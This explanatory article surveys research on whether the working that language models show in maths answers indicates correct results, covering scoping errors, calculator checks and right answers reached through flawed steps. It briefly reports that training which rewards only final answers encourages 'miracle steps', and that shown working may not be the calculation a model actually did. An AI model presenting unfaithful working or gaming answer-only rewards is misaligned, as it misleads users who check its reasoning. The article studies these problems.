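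They therefore compared three ways of getting an answer. In the first, they asked the model to reason step by step. In the second, they asked for only the final answer, without working. They call this the requested answer. In the third, they wrote the opening of the answer box into the model's reply and cut the reply off after at most 16 more tokens, which leaves no room for steps. They call this the forced answer.

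The main panel had 29 models with up to 35 billion parameters, all of them open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Eight had a built-in reasoning mode that the researchers could switch on and off. With the mode off in all but the last row, their average scores on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, were:

| How the models answered | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
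| Forced to answer at once | 43.1% | 39.6% |
| Asked for the answer alone | 56.6% | 53.3% |
| Asked to reason step by step | 95.5% | 90.2% |
| Built-in reasoning mode on | 84.6% | 85.5% |

Working in steps more than doubled the accuracy of these models. The reasoning mode scored lower than plain step-by-step prompting, mainly because some of its answers hit the length limit and the researchers counted those as wrong.

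For a stronger model, the measured gain from step-by-step prompting depends heavily on the baseline. The researchers also tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, with its reasoning mode off. On MATH-500, step-by-step prompting raised its accuracy by 16.0 percentage points over its forced answers but by only 2.7 points over its requested ones. The second gain is smaller because Qwen4-Max gave long answers to 79% of the questions even when asked for the answer alone, so its requested answers already included most of the benefit of working in steps. On GSM8K, the gains were 6.1 points over forced answers and 1.4 points over requested ones.

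Rewording the request is a cleaner test because it changes how often a model writes steps while the questions stay the same. Ariel and colleagues tried four wordings. In every model whose share of long answers varied enough to check, accuracy rose with that share on both maths sets, while the accuracy of forced answers hardly changed. In another test, on GSM8K, they put five examples with answers but no steps before the question. The share of long answers dropped from 43.7% to 4.0%, and accuracy fell by 5.67 points on average. The same examples raised the accuracy of forced answers by 2.87 points, so the examples themselves didn't cause the drop.

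The median gain was only 0.7 points on HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. The answers are mostly names, and a model that has found the right passages has little left to work out.

Longer reasoning can also improve accuracy. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip for running language models, reports that raising the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 increases its average over eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3%, but takes about 2.5 times as many output tokens. The paper also cites evidence that models trained to reason on general tasks get worse at financial problems, so a gain measured on competition maths may not carry over to a company's accounts.

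The answer with the most working isn't always the most likely to be right. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) varied the length of one small model's solutions by changing the instructions, from a plain request for the answer to a demand that it explain every step and check it twice. The model made the fewest errors at an intermediate length on both GSM8K and MATH-500.

### Harder questions draw more working

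Ariel and colleagues' experiment also comes close to testing working as a sign. When they asked for the answer alone on MATH-500, the models gave a long answer (more than 16 tokens) 43% of the time and a short one otherwise. The researchers could then compare how often each kind was right, and how often forced answers to the same questions were right:

| How the model responded to the request | Requested answer right | Forced answer to the same questions right |
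|---|---|---|
| At length | 38.0% | 17.7% |
| Briefly | 24.3% | 27.9% |

Long answers were right 13.7 points more often than short ones, and 20.3 points more often than forced answers to the same questions, where the models had to answer at once. The first gap is smaller because the questions that drew long answers were harder: 17.7% of forced answers to them were right, compared with 27.9% for the other questions. Comparing long answers with short ones therefore understates the benefit of writing at length. When the researchers prompted the models to reason step by step on the questions that had drawn long answers, 46.9% of the answers were right.

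The difficulty effect also appears within individual models. The researchers rated each question's difficulty by how often the other models' forced answers to it were wrong. On average, each 10 points of difficulty multiplied the odds of a long answer by 1.11, so a question 50 points harder had about 1.7 times the odds. Long answers were more likely on harder questions for 22 of the 29 models on MATH-500 and 23 of 28 on GSM8K. The effect was smaller than in the invented example, and here it reduced the advantage of answers with working but did not reverse it.

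About 30% of the requested answers were right overall. Long answers were right 38% of the time and short ones 24%, which correspond to likelihood ratios of roughly 1.4 and 0.74. A long answer is therefore weak evidence of correctness, though stronger than the presence of working in the earlier invented example, where the ratio was 1.06.

This estimate pools 29 models, so part of the difference between long and short answers may come from which models tend to write at length. The scoring also marked correct numbers wrong if they were in the wrong format. Long answers don't always contain a calculation, either. A language model that read a sample of the answers found a reasoning step in 68% of the long ones on MATH-500 and in none of the short ones. Many of the remaining long answers only added text such as a restatement of the question. Comparing answers by whether they contain a calculation,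 rather than by length, would probably show a somewhat stronger link with correctness.

The bigger problem is the setting. The researchers told these models not to show their working, so some answers included it and others didn't. When the researchers left that instruction out, every answer on GSM8K was longer than 16 tokens. With no short answers for comparison, readers could no longer use length to judge correctness.

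### When nearly every answer has working

A few years ago, language models showed their working less automatically. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, examined 200 of GPT-4's answers to instructions that they thought could benefit from an explanation. At least two of their three raters found an explanation in 137 of the answers, including 19 of the 26 answers to maths problems. At least two raters said they would explain their own reasoning to a friend who asked for only 11 of those 26 problems. Kunz and Kuhlmann didn't compare the accuracy of answers with and without explanations, although they had enough of both kinds to do so.

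Current models leave out their working much less often. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six widely used models with their thinking modes switched off as far as the settings allowed. A language model judged whether the text before each final answer contained an inference, such as a deduction or a computation. One short step was enough, even if it was wrong. On open-ended questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote such a step in 99.9% of its answers. People who labelled a sample agreed with the automated judge 98.8% of the time on average.

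If 99.9% of a model's answers show working, a reader can't use its presence to do much to separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose that 70% of the answers are right and that every answer without working is wrong. Seeing working would then raise the chance that an answer is right from 70% to 70.07%. This is true however much writing the steps helps the model get the right answer. Readers learn less from seeing steps as developers get their models to write them more reliably.

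Lei and colleagues found that models showed the least reasoning on yes-or-no questions, more on multiple-choice questions and the most when they had to produce their own answer. When the researchers added candidate answers to the same questions, models replied with the answer alone much more readily. Questions that ask for a calculated number are usually open-ended, so readers can expect models to show their working almost every time.

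### What a bare number may rest on

Most answers show their working, so a careful reader may suspect that an answer without it is a guess. Whether that suspicion is fair depends on why the working is missing.

A calculation may be missing because the user asked for a short answer. Lei and colleagues gave five models, with thinking modes fully off, strict instructions to reply with the answer alone. On open-ended questions, the share of replies containing only the answer rose from almost none to about 40%, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. Accuracy on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions stayed fairly stable. So telling a model to "just give the number" can make the number more likely to be wrong if the model has nowhere else to do the calculation.

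The problem may also be easy enough for the model to solve without writing anything down, which is true of far more problems than it used to be. PaLM solved 17.9% of GSM8K without steps in 2022, while the eight open models in Ariel and colleagues' table averaged 43.1% when forced to answer at once. Qwen4-Max probably solved about 90% that way. It was the most accurate of the study's 36 models, so with steps it probably scored at least the 95.5% that the eight open models averaged, and steps added only 6.1 points to its score. GSM8K has been public since 2021, so models may be recalling some answers from training. Even so, a bare answer to a school word problem is no longer a sign that a strong model has guessed.

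The amount of arithmetic a model can do internally isn't entirely fixed, either. Some models released since 2024 solve more maths problems when the prompt includes filler before the answer, such as a long count. The filler contains no steps towards the solution, so any extra calculation happens inside the model, where the reader can't see it. Wei and colleagues found no improvement when they tried dots as filler in 2022.

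When a commercial chatbot gives a bare number, the most likely explanation may be that the model did the calculation out of sight. Ariel and colleagues note that the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now reason by default and no longer accept requests to switch reasoning off. A bare "1,800" may therefore be the result of a long calculation, as in the Euclid's algorithm example in Anthropic's guide. Two bare numbers from the same product can also come from very different amounts of reasoning. *Exstill* describes how GPT-5 sends each request to either a fast model or a deeper reasoning model, depending on the request's complexity and the tools it needs, and how Gemini has a thinking level whose lowest setting keeps delay and cost down.

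Some systems answer without writing any reasoning. Ariel and colleagues mention a recent type, called a decision model, which scores a fixed set of options in a single pass and returns no text. Its answers never show working, whether they are right or wrong, so the absence of working doesn't indicate whether an answer is correct. The presence of working in DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers is uninformative for the same reason.

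When a model writes up its working after finishing its hidden reasoning, the calculation it shows may not be the one it did. Kunz and Kuhlmann give the example of someone who says that 12 divided by 4 is 3, and explains it by describing a pizza cut into 12 pieces and shared among four people. The pizza helps the listener understand, but the speaker may not have used it to get the answer. At least two raters found illustrative elements, such as examples, in 3 of GPT-4's 19 maths explanations.

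A missing calculation can therefore make a number more trustworthy, less trustworthy or neither, depending on why it is missing. If a user's instruction suppressed the steps and the model had no hidden reasoning, the number deserves less trust. If the model leaves out steps mainly on easy questions, bare answers may be right more often than the rest, as in the invented table. If the model did the full calculation in hidden reasoning, the number is about as likely to be right as one with the calculation shown. The likelihood ratio of 0.5 for missing working in the earlier example was invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ratio for a current chatbot.

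### A study that would measure it

Ariel and colleagues and Lei and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning for their main comparisons wherever they could, to see what happens without it. But when someone uses a chatbot, reasoning is switched on and mostly hidden. No published study seems to measure how often such a system is right when its visible answer contains a calculation and when it doesn't.

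A study could start with questions that people really ask and that have reliable reference answers, including many ordinary ones like the clinic's missed appointments. The researchers would put each question to a chatbot many times with no instruction about format. People who didn't know the reference answer would mark whether each reply contained a calculation, and others would score the final number. Dividing the share of right answers that show working by the share of wrong answers that do would give the likelihood ratio.

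Repeating each question would also help control for question difficulty. If the same model shows its working in some replies to a question but not in others, the researchers could compare those replies while holding difficulty constant. The study should report results with this adjustment for readers who can judge how hard a question is, and without it for readers who can't.

Answers without working would be scarce. If they made up only one in 1,000, as with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on open-ended questions, the researchers would need about 100,000 answers to collect 100 of them. Asking for short replies would produce more, but the researchers would then be studying replies to a different request, and those replies may be less accurate.

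A second experiment could separate the effect of doing a calculation from the effect of showing it. Researchers would save a model's completed hidden reasoning and have the model write two replies from it, one with only the number and one with working. If both replies gave the same number every time, the visible working would add nothing to accuracy, though readers could still check it. If the numbers sometimes differed, the researchers could see whether writing out the sums had corrected a mistake or introduced one. The experiment needs access to the hidden reasoning, so outsiders could run it on an open-weight model, but only the developer could run it on most commercial chatbots.

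## How can every sum be right and the answer still wrong?

When an answer shows its calculation, a reader can check the sums with a calculator. Answers D and E in the clinic example would both pass this check, yet both give the wrong number of missed appointments. Every sum can be right even if the model used the wrong numbers or combined them in the wrong way.

### Correct sums, wrong numbers

The simplest fault is a wrong input. Answer D wrongly uses 52 weeks, which makes its final figure 72 too high. ChatGPT made a similar mistake when it started from the wrong size of Go board.

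A model can also tie a genuine number to the wrong thing, period, unit, population or source. *Investigating Scoping Errors in Open-Domain Numerical Reasoning* (Smink, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, studies these scoping errors. In one case, a model checked the claim that US police shot and killed nearly 1,000 people between April 2020 and April 2021. Its evidence included a figure of 1,021 for 2020. For 2021, the evidence listed 73 officers shot dead and roughly 16 times as many civilians killed by police. The model multiplied 73 by 16 to get 1,168, added 1,021, and concluded that police had killed about 2,189 people in the period. Both calculations are right, but the total covers two calendar years and the claim covers about one.

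A model may have the right numbers but choose the wrong operation. Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026) quote an example in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*. A car drives 120 miles at 60 miles per hour and returns by the same road, averaging 45 miles per hour for the round trip. The task is to find its speed on the way back. Treating 45 as the midpoint of the two speeds gives 2 × 45 − 60 = 30. The sum is right, but the midpoint is the wrong average because the car spends longer on the slower leg. The full 240 miles took 240 / 45 = 5⅓ hours. The outward leg took 2 hours, so the return took 3⅓ hours, at 36 miles per hour.

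A calculation can also leave out a condition. In another problem from the same paper, a friend owns at least 200 eggs and has one left over whether she packs them in boxes of 12 or boxes of 13. What is the smallest number she could have? Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, correctly worked out that the number is one more than a multiple of 156, but answered 157, which is below the minimum of 200. The right answer is 2 × 156 + 1 = 313.

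Finally, the conclusion may not match the calculation. In answer E, no line produces the 2,400. You would see this gap in a graph, but not by checking the sums with a calculator. Smink gives an example in which a model was asked whether a company's liability was greater at the end of 2004 than at the end of 2005. The model noted that the liability rose from $527 million to $711 million and concluded that it was greater in 2005, but gave "yes" as its final answer.

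### How common scoping errors are

Smink sorts scoping errors by where the number came from. The model may copy a figure from the evidence and attach it to the wrong year or group. It may derive a figure from numbers that don't belong together, as in the police example. Or it may recall a figure from training and treat it as a fact about the case. One model rejected a claim that Congress had 278 Republicans because it recalled the figure 254, without checking which year the claim was about.

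To find out how often this happens, Smink had DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model whose chain of thought can be read, check numerical claims against retrieved evidence and, as a separate task, answer questions about companies' financial reports. An annotator then read 79 of the model's chains of thought alongside the question, the evidence and the final answer, marked scoping errors and arithmetic errors, and judged whether each error had contributed to a wrong answer.

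| | Fact-checking | Financial questions |
|---|---|---|
| Traces read | 38 | 41 |
| Traces with a scoping error | 17 (44.7%) | 11 (26.8%) |
| Scoping errors that contributed to a wrong answer | 6 of 17 (35.3%) | 9 of 11 (81.8%) |
| Traces with an arithmetic error | 2 | 10 |
| Arithmetic errors that contributed to a wrong answer | 0 of 2 | 6 of 10 |

Scoping errors were more common in fact-checking but reduced accuracy more in the financial questions, probably because the two tasks require different kinds of answer. A fact-check ends in one of three verdicts (true, false or conflicting), so a model can get a figure wrong and still choose the right verdict. A financial question usually ends in a number, so an error in a figure tends to carry through to the answer.

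In the financial questions, the annotator found scoping errors in 10 of the 15 traces with wrong answers but in only 1 of the 26 with right answers, so finding one was a strong reason to distrust the number. In fact-checking, scoping errors appeared in 9 of 19 traces with wrong verdicts and 8 of 19 with right ones, so finding one was almost no help in judging whether the verdict was right.

These rates come from a small sample and a single small model. A second annotator labelled about half the traces for scoping errors, and the two annotators agreed only modestly. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.312 before they settled their differences, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Whether a number has the wrong scope is partly a matter of judgement, so it is harder to check than a sum. Arithmetic errors were nearly as common as scoping errors in the financial questions, so a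 calculator would have helped there.

### A detector for scoping errors

Reading traces by hand is slow, so Smink built an automatic detector. It uses a second model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, as a judge, but breaks the job into small decisions:

1. A language parser lists the numbers in the trace, and those in the question and evidence, with the words around them.
2. Software compares the two lists. If a number in the trace also appears in the question or evidence, it counts as copied. Otherwise, the judge decides whether the model derived it or recalled it.
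3. The judge checks how the trace uses each number. A copied number must keep its original unit, period, population and conditions. A derived number must come from figures that can sensibly go together. A recalled number must be common knowledge or an openly stated assumption.
4. The judge gives each number a weight for how much the final answer depends on it, and the software scales the weights so that they add up to 1.
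5. The detector flags the trace if any wrongly scoped number has a weight of at least 1 / (2*n*), where *n* is how many different numbers the trace contains. In a trace with ten numbers, the threshold is 0.05.

The last two steps keep the detector from condemning a trace over a figure that the model mentioned in passing.

The detector found about 99% of the numbers in the sample, but it classified only 77% to 78% of them correctly. Its labels for whole traces agreed moderately with the human labels. On the full test sets, it flagged 35% of the fact-checking traces and 29% of the financial ones.

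Smink also tested whether the detector could help a system choose between answers. The model answered each financial question 20 times, and the system took the most common answer. Discarding the flagged traces before the vote raised accuracy from 68.5% to 69.0%, but for a second model it lowered accuracy from 65.8% to 65.7%. Pairing a small model trained on the detector's labels with another model that scored answers for correctness raised accuracy from 69.2% to 73.0%. The scope of a model's numbers therefore contains some useful information, but this detector extracts it only roughly.

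### Letting a program do the sums

One way to prevent arithmetic errors is to have the model write down the calculation and let ordinary software carry it out. Godara and Gupta describe such a system, EVICALC, in *Evidence First, Arithmetic Second* (2026). They entered it in a contest called DocSem, where each task supplies a PDF of page images and a question about a word problem somewhere inside it. The system must return the numerical answer and the label printed beside the passage that supports it.

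EVICALC reads the pages, selects a passage and asks a language model for an arithmetic expression. A Python program then evaluates the expression to 40 digits. For the clinic, the model might write 48 × 5 × 50 × 0.15, and the program would return 1,800. If the model wrote 52 instead of 50, the program would return 1,872 with the same precision.

EVICALC gave the right number on 92.17% of a public set of 217 practice tasks. In one recurring error, the arithmetic was exact, but the model took the value of *each* remaining item as the total for all of them. For example, if a shop has 8 lamps left, worth $30 each, the stock is worth $240, but the model would put it at $30. Godara and Gupta wrote a rule for reading this wording correctly and applied it to saved outputs, which raised the score to 98.62%. They wrote the rule after seeing the mistakes, so the gain might not be the same on new problems.

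In the final test of 1,730 tasks, EVICALC got both the number and the passage right only 8.61% of the time. The test documents that Godara and Gupta inspected were messier, with several story-like passages and administrative notes that echoed the question. One question was about the spread of a virus, but the text-recognition software had merged the virus story into a block headed "Purpose and reading note". The story therefore never reached the shortlist of candidate passages, and the system solved an unrelated problem about potted flowers. Other models later reworked some of the suspicious-looking answers and changed 207 of them, but they kept the passages already chosen.

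A right number with the wrong label also counted as a failure, so the 8.61% doesn't measure how often the numbers were wrong. We also can't attribute the gap between the two scores to the documents alone, because Godara and Gupta used different models and settings for the two runs. The virus task still gives a clear example of an error that a calculator couldn't catch.

Medical calculations show a similar pattern. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) tested a system in which code does the calculating. Of the remaining errors, 80 occurred because the system extracted the wrong information from the patient's notes. In the other 66, the information was right but the model generated a faulty program. One patient was taking atorvastatin, a drug for high cholesterol, but the system failed to infer the condition, which the risk score needed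 as an input.

Some of these inputs are easy to get wrong. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026), an audit of a medical calculation test, found that models sometimes took a value from the wrong hospital admission or recalled a different version of a formula from the one the test expected. Giving the models the formulas almost eliminated the second problem. For the model it examined most closely, the remaining errors were mainly wrongly extracted values and imprecise arithmetic. *From Scores to Steps* lists errors such as using yesterday's creatinine reading and leaving out the factor of 0.85 that a formula requires for women. Its remedy, looking up the formula and running the calculation in Python, raised GPT-4o's score on questions that use an equation from 44% to 64%, so the model still failed more than a third of them.

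### When the question is at fault

In all the errors so far, the question had a right answer that the model missed. Sometimes the question makes no sense, and careful arithmetic leads to a number nobody should accept.

Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems*, started with an ordinary problem. Zaid earns $6,000, spends two thirds on rent, donates a quarter of the rest and gives $700 to his daughter, which leaves him $800. They then changed the quarter to three quarters. Zaid now spends $4,000 on rent, donates $1,500 and gives his daughter $700, and a model replied that he would have −$200 left. Each step is correct, but even if −$200 is read as a shortfall, a useful answer would say that Zaid can't afford his plan.

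The team made 1,129 flawed problems by lightly editing existing ones. Some lacked necessary information or described an impossible situation. Others contained an invalid assumption, a muddled unit or conditions that contradicted each other. They gave the problems to 19 models, none newer than early 2025, and had a language model grade the replies: 1 for clearly identifying the flaw, 0.5 for partly identifying it and 0 for missing it. Four of the results show how much the models differed:

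| Model | Original problems solved | Average score on flawed versions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 89.4% | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 86.3% | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.9% | 0.82 |
| Grok-3-Reasoning | 94.2% | 0.89 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths, solved slightly more of the original problems than GPT-4o but detected far fewer of the flaws. Being good at solving maths problems evidently doesn't make a model good at detecting flaws in them. The two reasoning models did best, though reasoning models could also get stuck, and one kept correcting itself for more than 14,000 tokens.

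Most of the general-purpose and reasoning models could recognise an absurd statement, such as a vote count of −20, when it appeared on its own. They also did better with a hint. When Ma and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, to solve the problems "with criticism", its score on the flawed problems rose from 0.44 to 0.67, while its accuracy on the originals fell by about 1.4 percentage points. So the model could detect many of these flaws but often missed them without the hint.

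The scores measure whether a model detected the flaw, so they don't show how many of the misses had perfect arithmetic, as Zaid's did. Newer models may well detect more flaws, but a reader can't rely on that, because the arithmetic checks out on a calculator whether the answer is −$200 or $800.

### How many wrong answers are slips of calculation?

If most wrong answers came from bad sums, recomputing the sums would catch most of them. Yoshida and colleagues checked this by hand for Llama-3.3-70B. They went through 583 wrong answers to problems from MATH, the collection that MATH-500 comes from, and sorted the errors. Some answers had errors of more than one kind:

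| Kind of error | Count |
|---|---|
| Faulty logic, such as using a theorem where it doesn't apply | 230 |
| Misunderstanding the problem | 185 |
| Arithmetic, algebra or counting | 135 |
| Right result, but the wrong value in the final answer | 37 |
| Misremembering a formula or confusing two concepts | 32 |
| No real error by the model | 15 |

Errors in arithmetic, algebra and counting account for 135 of the 583 answers, or 23%. Checking with a pocket calculator wouldn't catch most of these either, because they involve mishandled algebra or miscounted items. Only 61 answers, about 10%, had an incorrect numerical calculation. In the 37 answers in the fourth row, as in answer E, the model's conclusion didn't match its working.

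Other studies found different proportions. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026) examined 50 wrong answers to questions about credit-card agreements and attributed 7 to calculation errors, some of which were miscounts of the days between two dates. The most common error was applying the wrong formula or contract rule. Setting the problem up wrongly, for example by misreading a percentage, was also the most common error in *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026), though one model also added 175, 140 and 280 and got 695 instead of 595.

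The split also varies between models. *Evaluating the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Underrepresented Mathematics Competition Problems* (2025) attributes an average of 5% of GPT-4o-mini's errors to computation, 11% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's and 30% of DeepSeek's. Within single topics, the shares of some error types jump between 0% and 100%, which suggests there were few errors to classify.

*DeduCE* (2025), by contrast, found that calculation errors outnumbered errors of logic and understanding. It tested models on altered versions of known problems, some with strange premises such as a week of 97 days. The result may be partly because its category of calculation errors is wider and includes rounding and mistakes carried over from earlier steps. The altered problems may also have required sums the models had rarely seen. Even so, calculation errors may not always be the minor problem.

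### What changes with better models and tools

None of these studies compares older and newer models on the same kinds of error. The next best evidence is how much a model improves with a calculator, since the gain indicates how many of its failures were due to arithmetic.

Xu and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Use Tools*, trained a model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. With the numbers 3, 5 and 9 and a target of 24, 3 + 5 + 9 = 17 is correct arithmetic but misses the target, which 3 × 5 + 9 reaches. Teaching the model to use a calculator raised its first-try success rate from 26.4% to 35.8%. Rewarding it for correct final answers, with no calculator, raised the rate to 50.6%, though that training may have improved its arithmetic too. Planning errors, in which the model's expression missed the target, were much more common in puzzles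 with four numbers than in those with three.

Stronger models seem to gain less from a calculator. *TPS-CalcBench* (2026) tests models on engineering calculations for the heat shielding of hypersonic vehicles. A calculator raised GPT-5.2's overall score by 2.1 points and Claude Sonnet's by 2.7, but it made neither model better at choosing the right formula. That was their main weakness, along with recognising which physical conditions applied. The puzzles and the engineering problems are too different to compare directly, but both results fit PaLM's, where correcting the equations fixed only about one in 25 wrong answers.

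As a model gets better at arithmetic, more of the remaining difficulty is in working out what to calculate. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Abstract to Contextual*, rewrote competition problems as stories and tested 61 models on them. In a harder version, they also hid some of the conditions in small puzzles. For example, they might give the number of different pairs that some indicator lights form (300) instead of the number of lights (25). GPT-5 solved 90% of one set of 30 problems in their original form, 80% as stories and 67% with hidden conditions.

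Cao and colleagues also checked whether the models had turned each story into the right mathematical problem. GPT-5 did so 81.4% of the time on average, and when it did, it got the right answer 82.7% of the time. Larger models tended to do better at both stages, and wrong set-ups accounted for most of the errors overall. When GPT-5 set up a problem correctly but still got it wrong, the cause may sometimes have been a slip and sometimes a poor choice of method. The study tested models from 2025 and earlier, so the strongest current ones probably do better at both stages.

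### What a calculator check can certify

A calculator can confirm that each equation in the working is true. For answer D, it confirms that 15% of 12,480 is 1,872, so if the clinic books 12,480 appointments a year and patients miss 15% of them, they miss 1,872. It can't confirm that the clinic books that many, that the question called for a percentage, that the question's conditions make sense together, or that the model reported the number it had worked out.

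The count by Yoshida and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much a passed check should raise a reader's confidence. If a calculator caught all 61 answers with numerical errors and never rejected a right answer, the other 522, or 90% of the wrong answers, would still pass. A right answer would then be about 1.1 times as likely to pass as a wrong one (1 / 0.90). A reader who was 70% confident in an answer before the check would be about 72% confident after it passed. If the check also caught every error of algebra and counting, that confidence would be about 75%.

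## How often is the answer right although the working is flawed?

An answer can be right or wrong whether or not its sums are correct. In the clinic example, answer F gives 48 × 5 as 250 instead of 240, but its final number is right because a second error happens to cancel the first.

The errors don't matter to someone who only wants the yearly figure, but a manager who uses the 250 from the first line to plan a week's staffing will plan for ten appointments that don't exist. There is also no reason to expect two errors to cancel out when the model does the same calculation for another clinic. Even many right answers don't show that the steps above them are right, so a score of 90% on a test that marks only final answers doesn't show whether the method the model displays would work on other questions.

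### Counting flawed steps

In *PROCESSBENCH*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had experts read 1,700 solutions in which twelve open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families had reached the right answer. The experts, who had doctoral-level training in mathematics, looked for the earliest faulty step in each one. Three experts had to agree on each solution, and the researchers brought in up to two more if the first three didn't.

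| Problems | Solutions with right answers | Solutions with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 200 | 7 (3.5%) |
| MATH (competition problems) | 500 | 94 (18.8%) |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 500 | 161 (32.2%) |
| Omni-MATH (harder olympiad problems) | 500 | 259 (51.8%) |

On the hardest set, slightly more than half of the right answers had a faulty step in their working. This rate rose with difficulty for every model, and no model was much worse than the others.

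These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The researchers discarded about 30% of solutions because too few experts agreed on them. Experts found it harder to agree on solutions with errors, so the true rates may be higher. But the researchers counted a missing justification as a fault, so some of the steps marked as faulty were incomplete rather than false.

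Yeadon and colleagues counted only false statements, and they tested newer models. Of the 154 physics solutions with right answers, 24 (16%) contained a false statement. The errors were harmless in all but two solutions (1%), where the argument for the answer itself failed. One of those two was for a question about how a mute on a violin's bridge changes the sound, including whether a certain resonance frequency goes up or down. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that an amplitude decreases, which is a different quantity. The frequency goes down because the mute adds mass.

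Medical calculations are closer to the clinic example. GPT-4o scored 62.7% when its final number only had to be within 5% of the reference answer. *From Scores to Steps* also required the right formula, inputs and arithmetic, and the score fell to 43.6%. The paper made the numerical tolerance much stricter at the same time, so flawed working explains only part of the drop. A 5% tolerance would accept answers C and D, which are about 4% too high. Some solutions that seem to have a right answer despite flawed working therefore have a wrong answer that is within the tolerance.

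### How a bad step leads to a good number

Some errors in the working don't change the answer. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) gives an example in which Jo is on page 90 of a 210-page book and was on page 60 an hour ago. The model subtracts the wrong way round and writes that she read 60 − 90 = −30 pages. It then drops the minus sign, divides the remaining 120 pages by 30, and correctly answers that she needs 4 more hours.

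Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, found a case in which the model needed only the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. It gave the sum as 3.31758 instead of about 3.847, but the whole-number part is 3 either way, so the answer was right. A calculator check would still reject the working.

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts such cases by how the flawed working led to the right answer. The researchers took a small Qwen model, trained it with rewards for right final answers, and had it solve 170 maths problems four times each. Four annotators read the solutions and found six patterns:

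| Pattern | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a condition | Dividing by *x* without checking that it isn't zero, when *x* turns out to be 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Testing *n* = 1, 2 and 3, then declaring a rule for every *n* | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writing several confused steps, then suddenly the right answer | 21 |
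| Unverified assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, when the largest possible one happens to be | 18 |
| Error that doesn't matter | Getting −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Some of these faults are much worse than others. Cancelling the sixes is a bad method because it gives 3/4 for 36/64, when the answer is 9/16. Forgetting to check that *x* isn't zero is less serious, because a reader can easily make that check once *x* turns out to be 2.

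One coincidence from the same study resembles answer F. The question gives a point's final position after six rounds of a process and asks where the point started. Each round consists of a reflection, a shift and another reflection. The model wrongly counted each of these three operations as a whole round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. The answer was right anyway, because two rounds of this process always return a point to where it started, and so do six. The model showed no sign of having noticed this.

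### Answers that appear from nowhere

In miracle steps, one of the six patterns, the working contains nothing that leads to the answer. Wang and colleagues give an example from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Llama-3.1-70B's solution looked orderly at a glance, with seven headings that included one for deriving a formula and one for simplifying it. Under each heading the model described what it was going to do, but it never wrote down a formula. It then gave the correct answer, 245.

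The model may have remembered the answer from its training data. The Miracle Steps study tested this by having its model answer without writing any steps and looking at its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems on which the model had produced miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other kinds of false-positive solution.

This fits the memory explanation but doesn't prove it, and the researchers describe it only as a correlation. The model could have worked out some of the answers internally, and with 64 candidates, one could easily be right by chance. If the model remembered the answer, the number may be reliable, but checking the working won't show that. Memory also won't help with a new problem that looks the same but has different numbers.

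The researchers then tested larger models on 32 problems for which the small model had reached the right answer only through flawed working. GPT-5's working was flawed in 4 of its 29 right answers, and o4-mini's in 12 of its 25. The researchers chose these problems because they tend to lead to flawed working, so the rates on ordinary questions are probably lower.

### More attempts, more lucky answers

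A common way to get better answers is to have a model solve a problem many times and pick the best attempt. Wang and colleagues did this with up to 256 attempts per problem, using a second model to score the solutions. Accuracy generally rose with the number of attempts, but a gap remained between the automatic score, based only on final answers, and the score after people had read the working. These readers ignored minor errors that didn't affect the answer, so overly strict marking is unlikely to explain the gap.

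Luck matters even more under Pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of *N* attempts gives the right answer. Answers in the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 1,024 times per problem would get about 64% of the problems right. Models don't guess at random, but the calculation shows how much luck can raise the score. In the Miracle Steps study, the small model's Pass@1024 on the 2024 AIME fell by 31 percentage points, to 26.7%, when attempts counted only if their working was also sound.

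Training can encourage flawed working when it rewards a right answer regardless of how the model reached it. *FAPO* (2025) found that right answers with flawed reasoning are most common early in training. They help the model improve quickly at first, but rewarding them can later keep it from learning to solve problems properly.

The researchers who studied miracle steps tried a different reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each training problem, and a small model learned to score solutions against it from 0 to 10. Training on these scores raised Pass@1024, counting only solutions with sound working, from 26.7% to 62.6%, and miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, probably because the solutions became longer and had more places for small slips.

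Gemini also judged whether the working was sound, so its judgements might have been biased towards a model trained on its own marking schemes. The researchers compared Gemini's judgements with human ones and found no sign of this bias. Gemini wrongly rejected 17% of the sound solutions from the model trained on marking schemes and 16% of those from the other model.

### Correct steps that skip the hard part

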